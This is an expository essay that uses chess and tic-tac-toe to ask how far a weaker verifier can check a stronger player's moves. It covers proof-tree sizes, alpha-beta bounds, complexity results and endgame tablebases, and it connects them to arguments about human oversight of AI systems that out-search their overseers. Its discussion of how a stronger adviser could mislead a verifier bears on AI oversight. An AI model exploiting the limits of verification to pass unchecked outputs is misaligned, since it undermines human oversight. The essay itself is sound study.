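# Can a weaker player check a stronger player's moves? Search-space size and the limits of verification

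## What it means to check a stronger player's move

Checking a move in a game such as chess means deciding whether a move someone else proposes is sound. The checker may be a much weaker player than the proposer. Club players who would never have found a grandmaster's sacrifice can often follow it once it is on the board, and can sometimes satisfy themselves that it works. Writers on AI safety are interested in this situation because people have to judge the output of AI systems that may search for solutions better than they do. Chess is a convenient example because its rules are complete and programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s.

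Suppose a chess engine, a program that searches through continuations and evaluates the resulting positions, plays far better than any human. White has a king and a rook against a bare king, and the engine proposes a rook move. A *verifier*, someone who knows the rules but plays far worse than the engine, must accept or reject it. The bare king never has more than eight squares to move to, so a patient verifier can go through every reply and White's answer to each until checkmate. Computed tables also hold the result for every such position. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play this ending, which forced checkmate however its opponent defended. Shannon adds that the problem was fairly simple because one can write down explicit rules for the side with the rook.

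The same engine, at the start of a game, proposes to advance White's king's pawn two squares. Black has twenty legal replies, White has about thirty answers to each, and the numbers stay near that level for most of the game. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one complete continuation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to work out the first move. Masters have played this pawn move for centuries and hardly anyone doubts it, but neither the verifier nor anyone else can prove that it is sound.

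### Game trees and game values

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so, as Shannon notes, every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The result of perfect play by both sides is the *game value* of the position. Shannon described this as "of the nature of an existence theorem", because the value exists but no practical method finds it for a general position. He remarked that two players of unlimited intellect would know the result before the first move, and either one would resign or they would agree a draw.

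In principle, one can compute the value from the *game tree*, a diagram of every legal sequence of moves from a position. Each step down the tree is one *ply*, a move by one player. The average number of legal moves in a position is the *branching factor*, about 35 in chess. The computation, called *minimax*, starts at the ends of the tree, where the rules fix the result, and works backwards. A position with White to move takes the value of White's best move, and a position with Black to move takes the value of the move that is worst for White.

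Tic-tac-toe, or noughts and crosses, is small enough to do this in full. In the position below it is X's turn.

```
X X .
O O .
X O .
```

The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, row by row, so 3, 6 and 9 are empty. A win for X scores +1, a draw 0 and a win for O −1. Taking square 3 completes X's top row and scores +1. Taking square 6 blocks O's middle row. O can then take square 3, which leads to a draw, or square 9, which lets X win on square 3. O picks the reply that is worse for X, so square 6 scores 0. Taking square 9 lets O complete the middle row and scores −1. X chooses the move with the highest score, so the position is worth +1.

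The same procedure, applied to the empty board, gives a draw. Lomont (2024) wrote a program for *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* that walks through the whole tree and counts its nodes. The tree has 549,946 nodes, of which 255,168 are finished games. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so there are only 5,478 different positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same. The size of a *search space* therefore depends on whether one counts sequences of moves or positions, and the two figures differ much more in larger games. Lomont also found that a program can play without losing from a lookup table of 96 entries. Such a program needs only one good move of its own in each position, but it must handle every move its opponent could make.

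### Four claims about a move

"The move is sound" can mean several things, and they do not take equal work to establish. Let P be the position, mP the position after the engine's move m, and v the game value for the side that makes the move (+1, 0 or −1). The verifier might want to check any of these claims:

- The move does not lose: v(mP) is 0 or +1.
- The move keeps a win: v(mP) is +1.
- The move is the best one: no other legal move leads to a higher value than v(mP).
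- The move is better than the one the verifier would have played, k: v(mP) is greater than v(kP).

In the tic-tac-toe position above, a verifier who had planned to play square 9 would be right to prefer square 6, which does not lose. But square 6 is not the best move, because another move wins.

To check that m "does not lose" or "keeps a win", the verifier can ignore the engine's other options and search only the branch after m, where every reply must have a satisfactory answer. "Keeps a win" is the stronger claim, since a winning move also does not lose, but it can be quicker to confirm. A forced mate in two ends after three plies, whereas a player who claims only a draw may have to defend for as long as the opponent keeps trying to win.

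To check that a move is "best", the verifier has to consider the other moves too, and how much work that takes depends on the value of P. In a won position, any winning move is best by this definition, so the claim reduces to "keeps a win". In a lost position, all moves are equally good. A drawn position takes the most work, because the verifier has to confirm that the engine's move holds the draw and that none of the thirty-odd alternatives wins. Checking "better than mine" usually takes less work because only one alternative matters. The verifier needs a lower bound on the value of the engine's move and an upper bound on the value of his own. If his own move allows a quick mate, he can find the upper bound in moments. If both moves draw, the claim is false, even if the engine's move looks much more promising.

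That last case points to a looser sense of "better" that game values do not capture. Shannon observed that in practice a win with an extra queen is easy and a win with an extra pawn may be very difficult, although to perfect players they are the same. In Lomont's experiments, two programs each played 100,000 games, moving second, against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The program that used a small table won 85,070 games and the program that used the full tree won 77,579. Neither lost a game, and every game they played against each other was a draw. The small-table program does better against a weak opponent, but a proof about game values would not show this.

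### Two ways of being weaker

A verifier can be weaker than the engine because he is less skilled at judging positions or because he has less computing time. His *budget* is the number of positions he can examine before he must decide. Strong play depends on both skill and computing time. In Shannon's account, a player follows some variations move by move until the position settles down, then judges the resulting positions. To illustrate the judging, Shannon gave a crude formula that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. He warned that such rules hold only statistically and are misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White a queen ahead. A verifier with a small budget may have to stop at such a point.

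A verifier with enough time would not need good judgement. The rules determine who has won at the end of a game, so even a verifier with no feeling for chess could make an *exhaustive check*, which examines every relevant reply and so proves the claim about the move. A verifier with good judgement but little time could not do this in most positions, though they would be better at every less complete kind of check.

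A modern engine is faster than the verifier and also gets more out of each position it examines. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that anyone could work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with pencil and paper. The reader infers that the machine may be faster than people but no more competent. A person could in principle do the calculations by hand, but Arbital's *Deep Blue* records that later programs play much better chess with much less computing power, so their strength can't come from speed alone. Giving the verifier more time makes up for the engine's speed, but not for what it gets out of each position, unless there is enough time for an exhaustive check.

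### Predicting a move and checking it

An argument about Deep Blue can seem to rule out checking altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict its moves exactly. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean unpredictability*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write a story about a superhuman mind. According to Arbital, the argument applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play to be possible. In tic-tac-toe, a person can learn to play perfectly, and then no opponent can outplay him.

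A weaker player has to pick out a move himself to predict it, but he is shown the move when he verifies it. Someone who overlooked a mate in three may well confirm it once he is told the first move. Failing to predict a move therefore doesn't show that he can't check it, so the Deep Blue argument leaves open whether a weaker player can check a stronger player's moves.

In chess, being told the best move can reduce a verifier's work by at most a factor equal to the number of legal moves. If he could reliably confirm the best move without further help, he could run the same check on each of the thirty-odd legal moves, play one that passed, and never choose worse than the engine. To reduce the work further, he needs more from the engine, such as its answers to the opponent's replies. The limit is much looser when the proposal is a long plan or a design, because there are too many candidates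 to try one by one.

The weaker player has some grounds for confidence without checking anything, because he can predict that Deep Blue will win even though he can't predict its moves. *Belief in Intelligence* compares him to a passenger in a strange city who can't tell which way the friend driving him will turn next but still expects to reach the airport. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the weaker player would assign to Deep Blue's moves. His forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but his forecast for the game is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found something he missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, he should expect to win sooner.

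According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a modern chess engine makes no mistakes that an ordinary player could recognise. This gives the player good reason to believe that the engine's move is at least as good as his own, provided the engine chooses its moves in order to win. But his belief rests on what he knows about the engine, and he hasn't examined the move itself. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random, could make the same move without deserving that trust.

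Some proposals are also impossible for a person to recognise as good even with the full design in hand. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of showing the blueprint of an air conditioner to someone from the tenth century. He understands the wish for a cool house, but he does not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor, so he has no reason to think the device will work. The chess verifier, by contrast, knows every rule that bears on the result and lacks only the time or skill to work out the consequences.

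### Rich domains and containable agents

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions. Its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and we cannot easily use its known rules to put absolute bounds on what can happen or what a player can achieve. Size alone does not meet the first condition. In Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, a short test on the pile sizes in binary notation shows who wins, however many matches there are. We can sometimes set the bounds in the second condition without searching. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

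*Cognitive containability* is a property of an agent within a domain, whereas richness is a property of the domain itself. Yudkowsky calls an agent uncontainable, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world because he knows it will not knock over the pieces. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable even on the board, provided it can act only by making marks on the grid. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that few practical problems come with a guarantee that the agent's actions are limited in this way.

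Checking one move requires less than containing the player who made it. In the king-and-rook ending, the verifier has to follow the consequences of a single rook move but doesn't need to know what else the engine might have done.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky applied this line of thought to advanced AI in a list of difficulties from 2022, MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded). If a system is smarter than us in its domain, he wrote, "we cannot mentally check all the possibilities it examines". Its outputs also pass through a huge and partly unknown world before their real consequences appear, and he concluded that people cannot tell by inspection whether those consequences will be good. As an argument about checking, the reasoning has four premises:

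1. An exhaustive check of a move needs a proof that fits the verifier's budget.
2. In large, irregular games no such proof fits.
3. No other kind of check gives equal assurance.
4. The decisions that matter in the oversight of AI systems resemble large, irregular games.

If all four are true, people who oversee an AI system that searches better than they do cannot be as sure about the decisions that matter as the verifier is in the king-and-rook ending.

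## How many positions a proof needs

The first premise is that an exhaustive check needs a proof that fits the verifier's budget. The proof is much smaller than the game tree. To show that White can force a win, the verifier needs one good move for White in each position where it is White's turn, and every reply by Black. These moves form a part of the game tree called a *proof tree*, and its size determines whether a complete check is possible.

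### A forced win in three plies

In the tic-tac-toe position below it is X's turn, and someone claims that X wins by taking square 7, the bottom left corner.

```
X O .
. X .
. . O
```

Taking square 7 creates two threats, because X can then complete the left column on square 4 or a diagonal on square 3. O has four legal replies, and none of them wins at once or stops both threats.

```
X takes 7
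  O takes 3:  X takes 4 and wins
  O takes 4:  X takes 3 and wins
  O takes 6:  X takes 3 and wins
  O takes 8:  X takes 3 and wins
```

These four lines prove the claim. The whole game tree to the same depth has 60 lines, because X has five first moves, O has four replies to each, and X then has three squares left. X could also have won by taking square 4, which also creates two threats, but the proof doesn't need to include that move. It must include all four of O's replies. A proof that left out O's move to square 4 would cover three of the four replies but would not prove the claim, since that move might have saved O.

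### The smallest proof in a uniform tree

To see how proofs grow, it helps to imagine a *uniform* tree, in which every position has exactly b legal moves and every line is d plies long. The positions at the ends of the lines are the *leaves*, and there are b^d of them. Suppose White moves first, each leaf has a known value, and the verifier wants to establish the exact value v of the starting position. He has to prove two things:

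- White can get at least v. One White move in each position is enough, but all b of Black's replies count. Black moves on ⌊d/2⌋ of the plies (half of d, rounded down), so this proof tree has b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves.
- Black can hold White to v. One Black move in each position is enough, but all b of White's moves count. White moves on ⌈d/2⌉ of the plies (half of d, rounded up), so this proof tree has b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves.

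The two trees have one leaf in common, at the end of the line in which both players follow their own proofs. The total is therefore

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 leaves.

With three moves in each position and two plies, a proof needs 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 of the nine leaves. Say White can play A, B or C, and Black's three replies to A lead to values of 15, 18 and 20. Black would choose 15, so A is worth 15. If one reply to B leads to 10, B is worth at most 10, and Black's other two replies to B no longer matter. If one reply to C leads to 12, the verifier can drop C too. Skipping the remaining replies is called a *cutoff*, and the standard search method that looks for cutoffs is *alpha-beta pruning*.

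The Chess Programming Wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961. Knuth and Moore (1975) gave the classic proof in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, and Hsu (2025) goes through it step by step in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*. Hsu numbers the moves in each position from best to worst, so the string 2.1.4.1 stands for the second-best move, the best reply, the fourth-best move and the best reply. If the search always tries the best move first, it examines exactly those positions in which at least one player has made the best move every time. Hsu also gives Knuth and Moore's theorem that alpha-beta pruning is optimal: for any other method of computing the value, the moves can be reordered so that alpha-beta looks only at leaves the other method also looks at. In a uniform tree, any method that works by evaluating leaves must therefore evaluate at least as many as the formula gives.

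For chess, with b = 35 and d = 6, the minimum is 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 leaves. The whole tree has 35⁶ leaves, or about 1.84 billion, so the proof needs roughly one leaf in 21,000.

### What advice is worth

The search reaches this minimum only if it tries the right move first, and a stronger player can say which move that is. Suppose the engine proposes a move for White and claims that it guarantees a certain result within six plies, counting the proposed move. Because the claim is that White gets at least this result, the verifier needs only White's proof tree, not Black's.

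If he examined every move for both sides, he would have to look at 1.84 billion leaves. Knowing which first move to check reduces this to 35⁵, about 52.5 million. If the engine also gives its answer to each of Black's 35 replies, and then to each of the 1,225 replies that can follow, 35³ or 42,875 leaves remain, because Black moves on three of the six plies. More advice about White's moves can't reduce this number, since each leaf follows a different series of choices by Black.

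The verifier does not have to trust the engine. If the engine gives a bad answer, one of the leaves turns out worse than claimed and the check fails. As long as the verifier knows the true value of every leaf, a bad move cannot pass the check, though bad advice can leave a good move unproven.

A verifier who can examine N positions reaches a depth of log N / log 35 by checking every move, and about twice that depth by getting the right move wherever a single move is enough. The depths in the table are calculated from the uniform model, not measured. The middle column uses Hsu's estimate that an average alpha-beta search, with no guidance about which move is best, reaches about four-thirds of the depth of a full search.

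| Budget (positions) | Every move examined (plies) | Average alpha-beta search (plies) | With advice (plies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 1 trillion | 7.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

A verifier that examines a million positions with a perfect adviser can look as far ahead as one that examines all of a trillion positions without one. The adviser saves a lot of work but adds only four plies of depth. Even 15.5 plies is fewer than eight moves by each side.

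Being told the right move mostly makes up for poor judgement, so a verifier who judges positions well but has little time gains much less from it. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) examined how often tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello find the right move without an adviser. In positions where a cutoff occurred, the first move tried caused it more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time, except near the leaves, where the rate fell to about 90 per cent (75 per cent for the Othello program). The paper also cites reports that chess programs of the period examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions. Telling such a program the right move everywhere would therefore save it at most a little over half its work, which is not enough to search one ply deeper. These programs were looking for the best move by their own evaluation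 at a fixed depth, and a slightly shallower search is a good guide to that. They would have been worse at guessing a sacrifice that pays off twenty plies later.

### When the lines stop before the game does

All these counts assume that the verifier knows the value of each leaf. In the tic-tac-toe example he does, because X has three in a row. In chess, a line of six or even fifteen plies seldom reaches the end of the game, so he has to judge the positions where his lines stop. He has then shown that White can reach positions he thinks are good, and his conclusion is only as reliable as his judgment of those positions.

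Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives an example of how this goes wrong. A white bishop attacks Black's queen, and Black cannot save it in the long run. But Black can block the bishop with a pawn, and do so again after each capture, until four pawns are gone. The four pawn moves and four captures use up eight plies. A program that stops there may score the position as if Black had given up four pawns to save the queen, although the queen is lost soon afterwards. This can happen even though the search covers every legal reply within its depth. An adviser could therefore mislead the verifier by steering him towards such positions. The verifier is protected against bad advice only where the rules, and not his own judgement, settle the value of the positions at which the search stops.

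### Proving a claim and refuting it

To confirm a claim over six plies, the verifier has to look at all 42,875 leaves of the proof tree. If the engine has committed to an answer in every position, he can refute the claim with one six-ply line that ends badly for White, and anyone who knows that line can show it to him in a few seconds.

The weaker player may not find a failing line by himself. If only one of the 42,875 lines fails and he tries 100 of them at random, his chance of hitting it is about 0.2 per cent. Some checking schemes therefore have a second strong player look for the flaw.

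A move can still win even if the engine's proof is flawed, because the engine may have had a better answer. Showing that the move does not win requires a proof tree for Black, with one Black reply in each position and every continuation for White. In the tic-tac-toe position above, suppose someone had claimed that X wins by taking square 3, the top right corner. O replies on square 7, which blocks the diagonal and threatens to complete the bottom row on square 8. If X takes 4 or 6, O wins on 8. If X takes 8, O takes 4 and the game ends in a draw. O's proof has three lines, while the proof that square 7 wins had four.

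Refuting a move can take nearly as much work as proving one. In the uniform model, a proof and a refutation over five plies, with White making the last move, each have 1,225 leaves. Over six plies, a proof has 42,875 leaves and a refutation has 1,225, because Black has three turns while White chooses freely only twice after the proposed move. Refutation saves much more work when the engine has written down its whole plan, because one failed line is then enough to refute the plan.

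### What the four claims cost

The same model gives the number of positions a verifier would have to examine to check each claim. The figures below are again calculated for b = 35. They assume that the verifier is given the right move, for whichever side needs it, wherever one move is enough.

| Claim | Leaves over 5 plies | Leaves over 6 plies |
|---|---|---|
| The move does not lose, or the move keeps a win | 1,225 | 42,875 |
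| The move is better than the verifier's own | 2,450 | 44,100 |
| The move is the best one, in a drawn position | 42,875 | 84,525 |
| The exact value of the position | 44,099 | 85,749 |
| Whole game tree, for comparison | 52,521,875 | 1,838,265,625 |

Confirming that a drawing move is best takes so much work because the verifier must rule out a win for each of the other 34 moves. For each one, it has to check one good reply by Black and every White continuation after it. This adds 34 × 35², or 41,650, leaves at a depth of either five or six plies. That roughly doubles the work at six plies but increases it 35-fold at five, where the proof for the move itself is much smaller.

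A winning move needs none of this extra work, and comparing the engine's move with the verifier's own adds only 1,225 leaves. A verifier who can check only a few positions therefore does well to test whether the move is good enough, or better than his own, and leave open whether it is the best.

### Repeated positions and forcing moves

Unlike in a uniform tree, the same position in a real game can turn up in many lines, and a verifier who keeps notes has to work it out only once. Plaat and colleagues measured how much this saves when the right move is known in advance. Each of their programs first searched a position in the ordinary way and stored the best move it found at every point. The researchers then erased everything except those moves and ran the search again, using the stored moves as an "oracle" to choose what to try first. They compared the result with another run in which the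 program could also reuse its conclusions about positions it had already examined.

Reusing results for repeated positions cut the number of leaves by a factor of 4 in chess at nine plies and by a factor of 9 in checkers at fifteen plies. A move in these games changes only a few squares, so the moves A, B, C often lead to the same position as C, B, A. The reduction was smaller in Othello, where one move can turn over many discs, so the order of moves matters more.

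In chess this saving is modest. Each extra ply multiplies the work of a verifier with perfect advice by about 5.9, the square root of 35, so a factor of 4 is worth less than one ply. The saving compounds with depth. Plaat and colleagues put it at 10 to 20 per cent of the effective number of moves per position, and a reduction of about 14 per cent at every ply gives a factor of 4 after nine plies. At that rate the factor after forty plies would be about 470, but a proof tree of that depth has 35²⁰, or nearly 10³¹, leaves. Plaat and colleagues add that the savings can be much larger in endgames with only a few pieces.

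Forcing moves can help far more. A player in check usually has very few legal moves, so a series of checks keeps the proof tree narrow. If Black never has more than three replies, a proof that runs for twelve moves by each side has at most 3¹², or 531,441, leaves. A limit of a million positions then allows a proof of 24 plies instead of 7.8. This is why a club player can follow a long mating attack to the end yet be unable to confirm a quiet move that gains a small advantage.

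The choice of winning move therefore affects the size of the proof. Plaat and colleagues describe a position with two adequate moves, one that starts a series of checks winning a queen and another that leads through quiet moves to a slight positional advantage. Ordinary programs stop at the first adequate move they find. When the researchers instead looked for the one that needed the smallest search at every point, the tree shrank by a factor of 1.16 in chess at five plies, 1.5 in Othello at seven, and between 4 and 5 in checkers at nine and ten. Checkers gained most because players must capture when they can, so some moves leave the opponent with hardly any choice. In chess the number of legal moves varies little except when a king is in check. These figures are rough because the searches were shallow and covered few positions.

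An engine built to help a verifier would look for the win with the smallest proof tree, which may not be the fastest win or the one a strong player would find most natural. It could not count on finding that tree, because parts of a proof can share positions. Plaat and colleagues point out that one would have to list all possible proofs to be sure which is smallest, which they call computationally intractable.

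### Chess on larger boards

The Knuth-Moore minimum applies to a verifier who evaluates a position by searching down to the leaves. A theorem can make that search unnecessary, as the test for Nim does. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that even a moderately sized game of Nim has more possible moves than chess, so chess can't be hard merely because it is big.

Computer scientists look for shortcuts of this kind by letting the board grow. They imagine chess on a board of n by n squares, with more pieces as n increases, and ask how the work of deciding whether White can force a win grows with n. Work that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, is *polynomial*. Work that grows like 2ⁿ is *exponential* and soon becomes hopeless. The answer depends on how long the game may last, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems*,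 set out:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can White force mate within a fixed number of moves, such as two? | Polynomial time |
| Can White force mate within a number of moves that is polynomial in n? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can White force mate in any number of moves? | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME is the class that it can solve in exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it as hard as any of them. Storer proved the PSPACE result in *On the complexity of chess* (1983). That result more closely matches chess as people play it, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Captures and pawn moves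 eventually run out, so this rule keeps game length polynomial.

The EXPTIME result comes from Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's 1981 paper, *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. According to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022), they started with a two-player game about logical formulas that other researchers had already shown to require exponential time, and translated its positions into chess positions with the same winner. A fast method for large-board chess would therefore also solve the formula game quickly, which is impossible. Demaine (2012), in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, calls results of this type one of the few true lower bounds in the theory, because they do not rest on an unproved assumption. Storer's result does rest on one, namely that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution.

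For a verifier, the more important question is whether the stronger player could write a short proof. NP is the class of problems whose true answers always have a polynomial-length proof that a reader can check in polynomial time. If every win on the n-by-n board had such a proof, NP would equal EXPTIME, or PSPACE for games of bounded length. Most computer scientists think both are very unlikely, but nobody has ruled them out. Demaine suggests that some won endgames in the board game Amazons may lack such a proof, since it would have to rule out every better line of play for the opponent. These limits apply to proofs that the verifier reads, and a verifier who can question the stronger player can sometimes do better.

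A proof can be too long to check even if it has no branches. In a *helpmate* problem, both sides cooperate, and the question is whether any legal sequence of moves leads to checkmate. This matters in real games because a player who runs out of time loses only if the opponent could still checkmate him. A single line of moves proves that the answer is yes, with no hostile replies to consider, but Brunner and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete on n-by-n boards. They cite earlier examples of pairs of legal positions where getting from one to the other takes exponentially many moves. A verifier could easily check each move but could not read the whole line.

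The theorems describe how difficulty grows with n, so they prove nothing about the ordinary 8-by-8 board. Eppstein's online list, *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, classifies 8-by-8 chess as a finite game. It has a fixed number of positions, and a large enough table would give the answer to each of them immediately. The theorems also concern the hardest positions that anyone can construct. Demaine notes that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein leave the starting position unspecified, and Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), who proved a similar result for Go, say that their result has no a priori relevance to play from an empty board.

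People disagree about whether the results even suggest anything about ordinary chess. Fraenkel thinks they make an easy strategy for chess rather unlikely. In *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a discussion on a foundations-of-mathematics mailing list, a contributor named Chow took them as prima facie evidence that chess will always have a hard core of tactics that resists simple analysis. Another contributor replied that the connection with the ordinary game is extremely remote. Both have a point. A neat theorem like the one for Nim would probably apply to boards of every size, and the results rule out any theorem that would give a fast method for all sizes. But a verifier with a particular position on an ordinary board wants to know whether that position has a small proof tree, and can find out only by examining the position.

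## Small endgames, where every move can be checked

With only a few pieces on the board, a computer can work out the result of perfect play from every position in advance. The results are stored in a *tablebase*, or endgame table, which covers each position that can arise with a given set of pieces and usually includes some measure of how long a win takes. Thomas Ströhlein built the first such tables by computer for his doctoral thesis in 1970, and programmers have since covered essentially all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. In these endings a verifier can check any move, however strong the player who proposed it.

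### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build these tables by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games and works back. In king and rook against king, with White holding the rook, the three pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways. The kings can't stand next to each other, which leaves 223,944 positions when it is Black's turn. When it is White's turn, the rook also can't be attacking the black king, because Black would have had to escape the check on the previous move. That leaves 175,168. The total is 399,112 positions, or about 50,000 if rotations and reflections count as the same.

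*Formally Verified Endgame Tables* (Leslie-Hurd, 2013) sets out the procedure as a short program. The program gives each position a *depth to mate*, the number of moves White needs to force checkmate.

1. Give the number 0 to every position in which Black is in checkmate. There are 216 of them. Give all other positions ∞, to show that the program has not yet found a forced mate.
2. Go through the positions with White to move. Each gets 1 plus the smallest number among the positions White can move to.
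3. Go through the positions with Black to move, leaving out the checkmates. Each gets the largest number among the positions Black can move to. The number stays at ∞ if Black can capture the rook or has no legal move (stalemate), because the game is then a draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a whole round changes nothing.

These are the minimax rules, applied to all positions together instead of down a single tree. The table below follows one chain of entries. Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side.

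| White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Depth | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | c8 | a8 | Black | 0 | Checkmate |
| b6 | c1 | a8 | White | 1 | Rook to c8 is checkmate |
| b6 | c1 | b8 | Black | 1 | Black's only legal move is king to a8 |
| b6 | c1 | b8 | White | 2 | Rook to c2 leaves Black with the same single move |

When the numbers stop changing, the largest is 16, so White never needs more than 16 moves to win. The number is still ∞ in 22,244 positions, all with Black to move. In 22,176 of them Black can capture an undefended rook, and the other 68 are stalemates.

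In larger endings, a capture or a pawn promotion can lead to a position with different pieces. That position belongs to another table, which programmers have to compute first.

### Checking a move and checking the table

The verifier checks a move by looking up the resulting position in the table. Suppose the engine proposes rook to c2 in the last row of the example. The resulting position has depth 1, so the move keeps the win. To confirm that a move is the best one, he also looks up the alternatives. White has at most 22 legal moves in this ending, so he needs at most 22 lookups to check this claim, even though it is the most laborious one to check in the uniform model.

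If the verifier does not trust the table, he can check it in a single pass by testing whether each entry follows from the entries one move later according to steps 1 to 3. For king and rook against king, this takes fewer than six million lookups, which is trivial for a computer.

A table that passes this test must be correct. If a position with White to move has depth 5, White has a move to a position of depth 4, and every reply by Black leads to a position of depth 4 or less. The number falls with each White move until it reaches 0, and the verifier can confirm from the rules that positions of depth 0 are checkmates. If a position has depth ∞, no White move leads to a finite number, and Black either has a reply that keeps the number at ∞ or is in stalemate, so White can never force mate. As with a proof tree, the verifier doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the table, because a false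 entry would create an inconsistency somewhere.

The table is also a much smaller proof than a proof tree because it stores each position only once. If Black had three replies at every turn, a proof tree for a 16-move win would have 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) lines. The table proves that win and all the others with 399,112 entries.

### Seven pieces, and part of eight

Each added piece greatly increases the number of positions, because it can stand on about sixty squares and there are more combinations of pieces to cover. The table below gives the totals, with mirror images counted once. The storage figures are for the Syzygy format, which the programmer Ronald de Man released in 2013. Syzygy tables record the result and the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. Tables that record the distance to mate are larger, at about 140 terabytes for seven pieces.

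| Pieces | Sets of pieces | Positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 4 | 30 | 125 million | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 110 | 25.9 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 365 | 3.79 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 1,001 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 2,520 | 38,176 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Bojun Guo and de Man finished the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018. The tables were the first free seven-piece set, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Anyone can look up a position on the site. Since 2020, the rules of international correspondence chess have let a player claim a win or a draw based on a seven-piece table, without playing out the ending.

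Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables. In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas produced a partial set for Lichess, restricted to positions with at least one pair of opposing pawns. It takes up 69 terabytes and covers about 500 trillion positions. These are only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that they include about half of those that players reach in endings.

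De Man has written a program that could in principle compute the full set of 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. He reported in a May 2026 forum thread, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, where he posts as syzygy, that he had made two of them. One, four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. That table is about 48 times smaller than some of the others because it has identical pieces. He estimated about 12 days for each of the largest tables without pawns and about a month for the largest with one pawn. Another programmer, Urban Koistinen, guessed that he could make a simpler version of the full set in three years using 150 large disks, at five hours a table, and planned to try in the summer of 2026. De Man thought five hours was far too optimistic. In his view, the real obstacle is finding someone to host two petabytes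 of data.

Retrograde analysis makes even this conceivable. In *Tablebase suggestion*, another 2026 thread, syzygy invited readers to work out how long it would take to fill a single eight-piece table by having an engine look at each position for ten milliseconds. Kirill Kryukov supplied the number of positions for one ending, about 64.5 trillion, which is not among the fifty largest. With 1,000 processors, the engine would need about 20 years, and the table would contain the engine's evaluations instead of proved results.

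### What the verifier trusts when the table is too big to read

At one second per entry, a person could read through the 50,000 distinct positions of king and rook against king in 14 hours. The seven-piece tables would take about 13 million years, so a program has to check them. The argument that a consistent table must be correct then depends on three conditions, each of which has failed at some point: the program applies the real rules of chess, the smaller tables it draws on are right, and the machine has stored and read the numbers properly.

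Leslie-Hurd lists several faulty tables. In some found in 2002, generated by a program called FEG, queens, rooks and bishops could jump over pawns. A table with this fault can be consistent but describe a different game, so a checking program with the same fault will find nothing wrong. Eugene Nalimov's check on his widely used tables was not independent. Hurd and Haworth point out in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that it shared 80 per cent of its code with the program that generated the tables. The check did catch some bad tables, and nobody had found an error in the published ones.

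Errors also spread from small tables to large ones. FEG failed to count positions that were already checkmate in endings where White can win only by an immediate mate, such as two knights against a bare king. According to Hurd and Haworth, this affected seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and later many six-piece tables that Bourzutschky computed before he spotted the problem. A test of a single ending would miss this mistake, because the larger table follows correctly from the wrong values in the smaller one.

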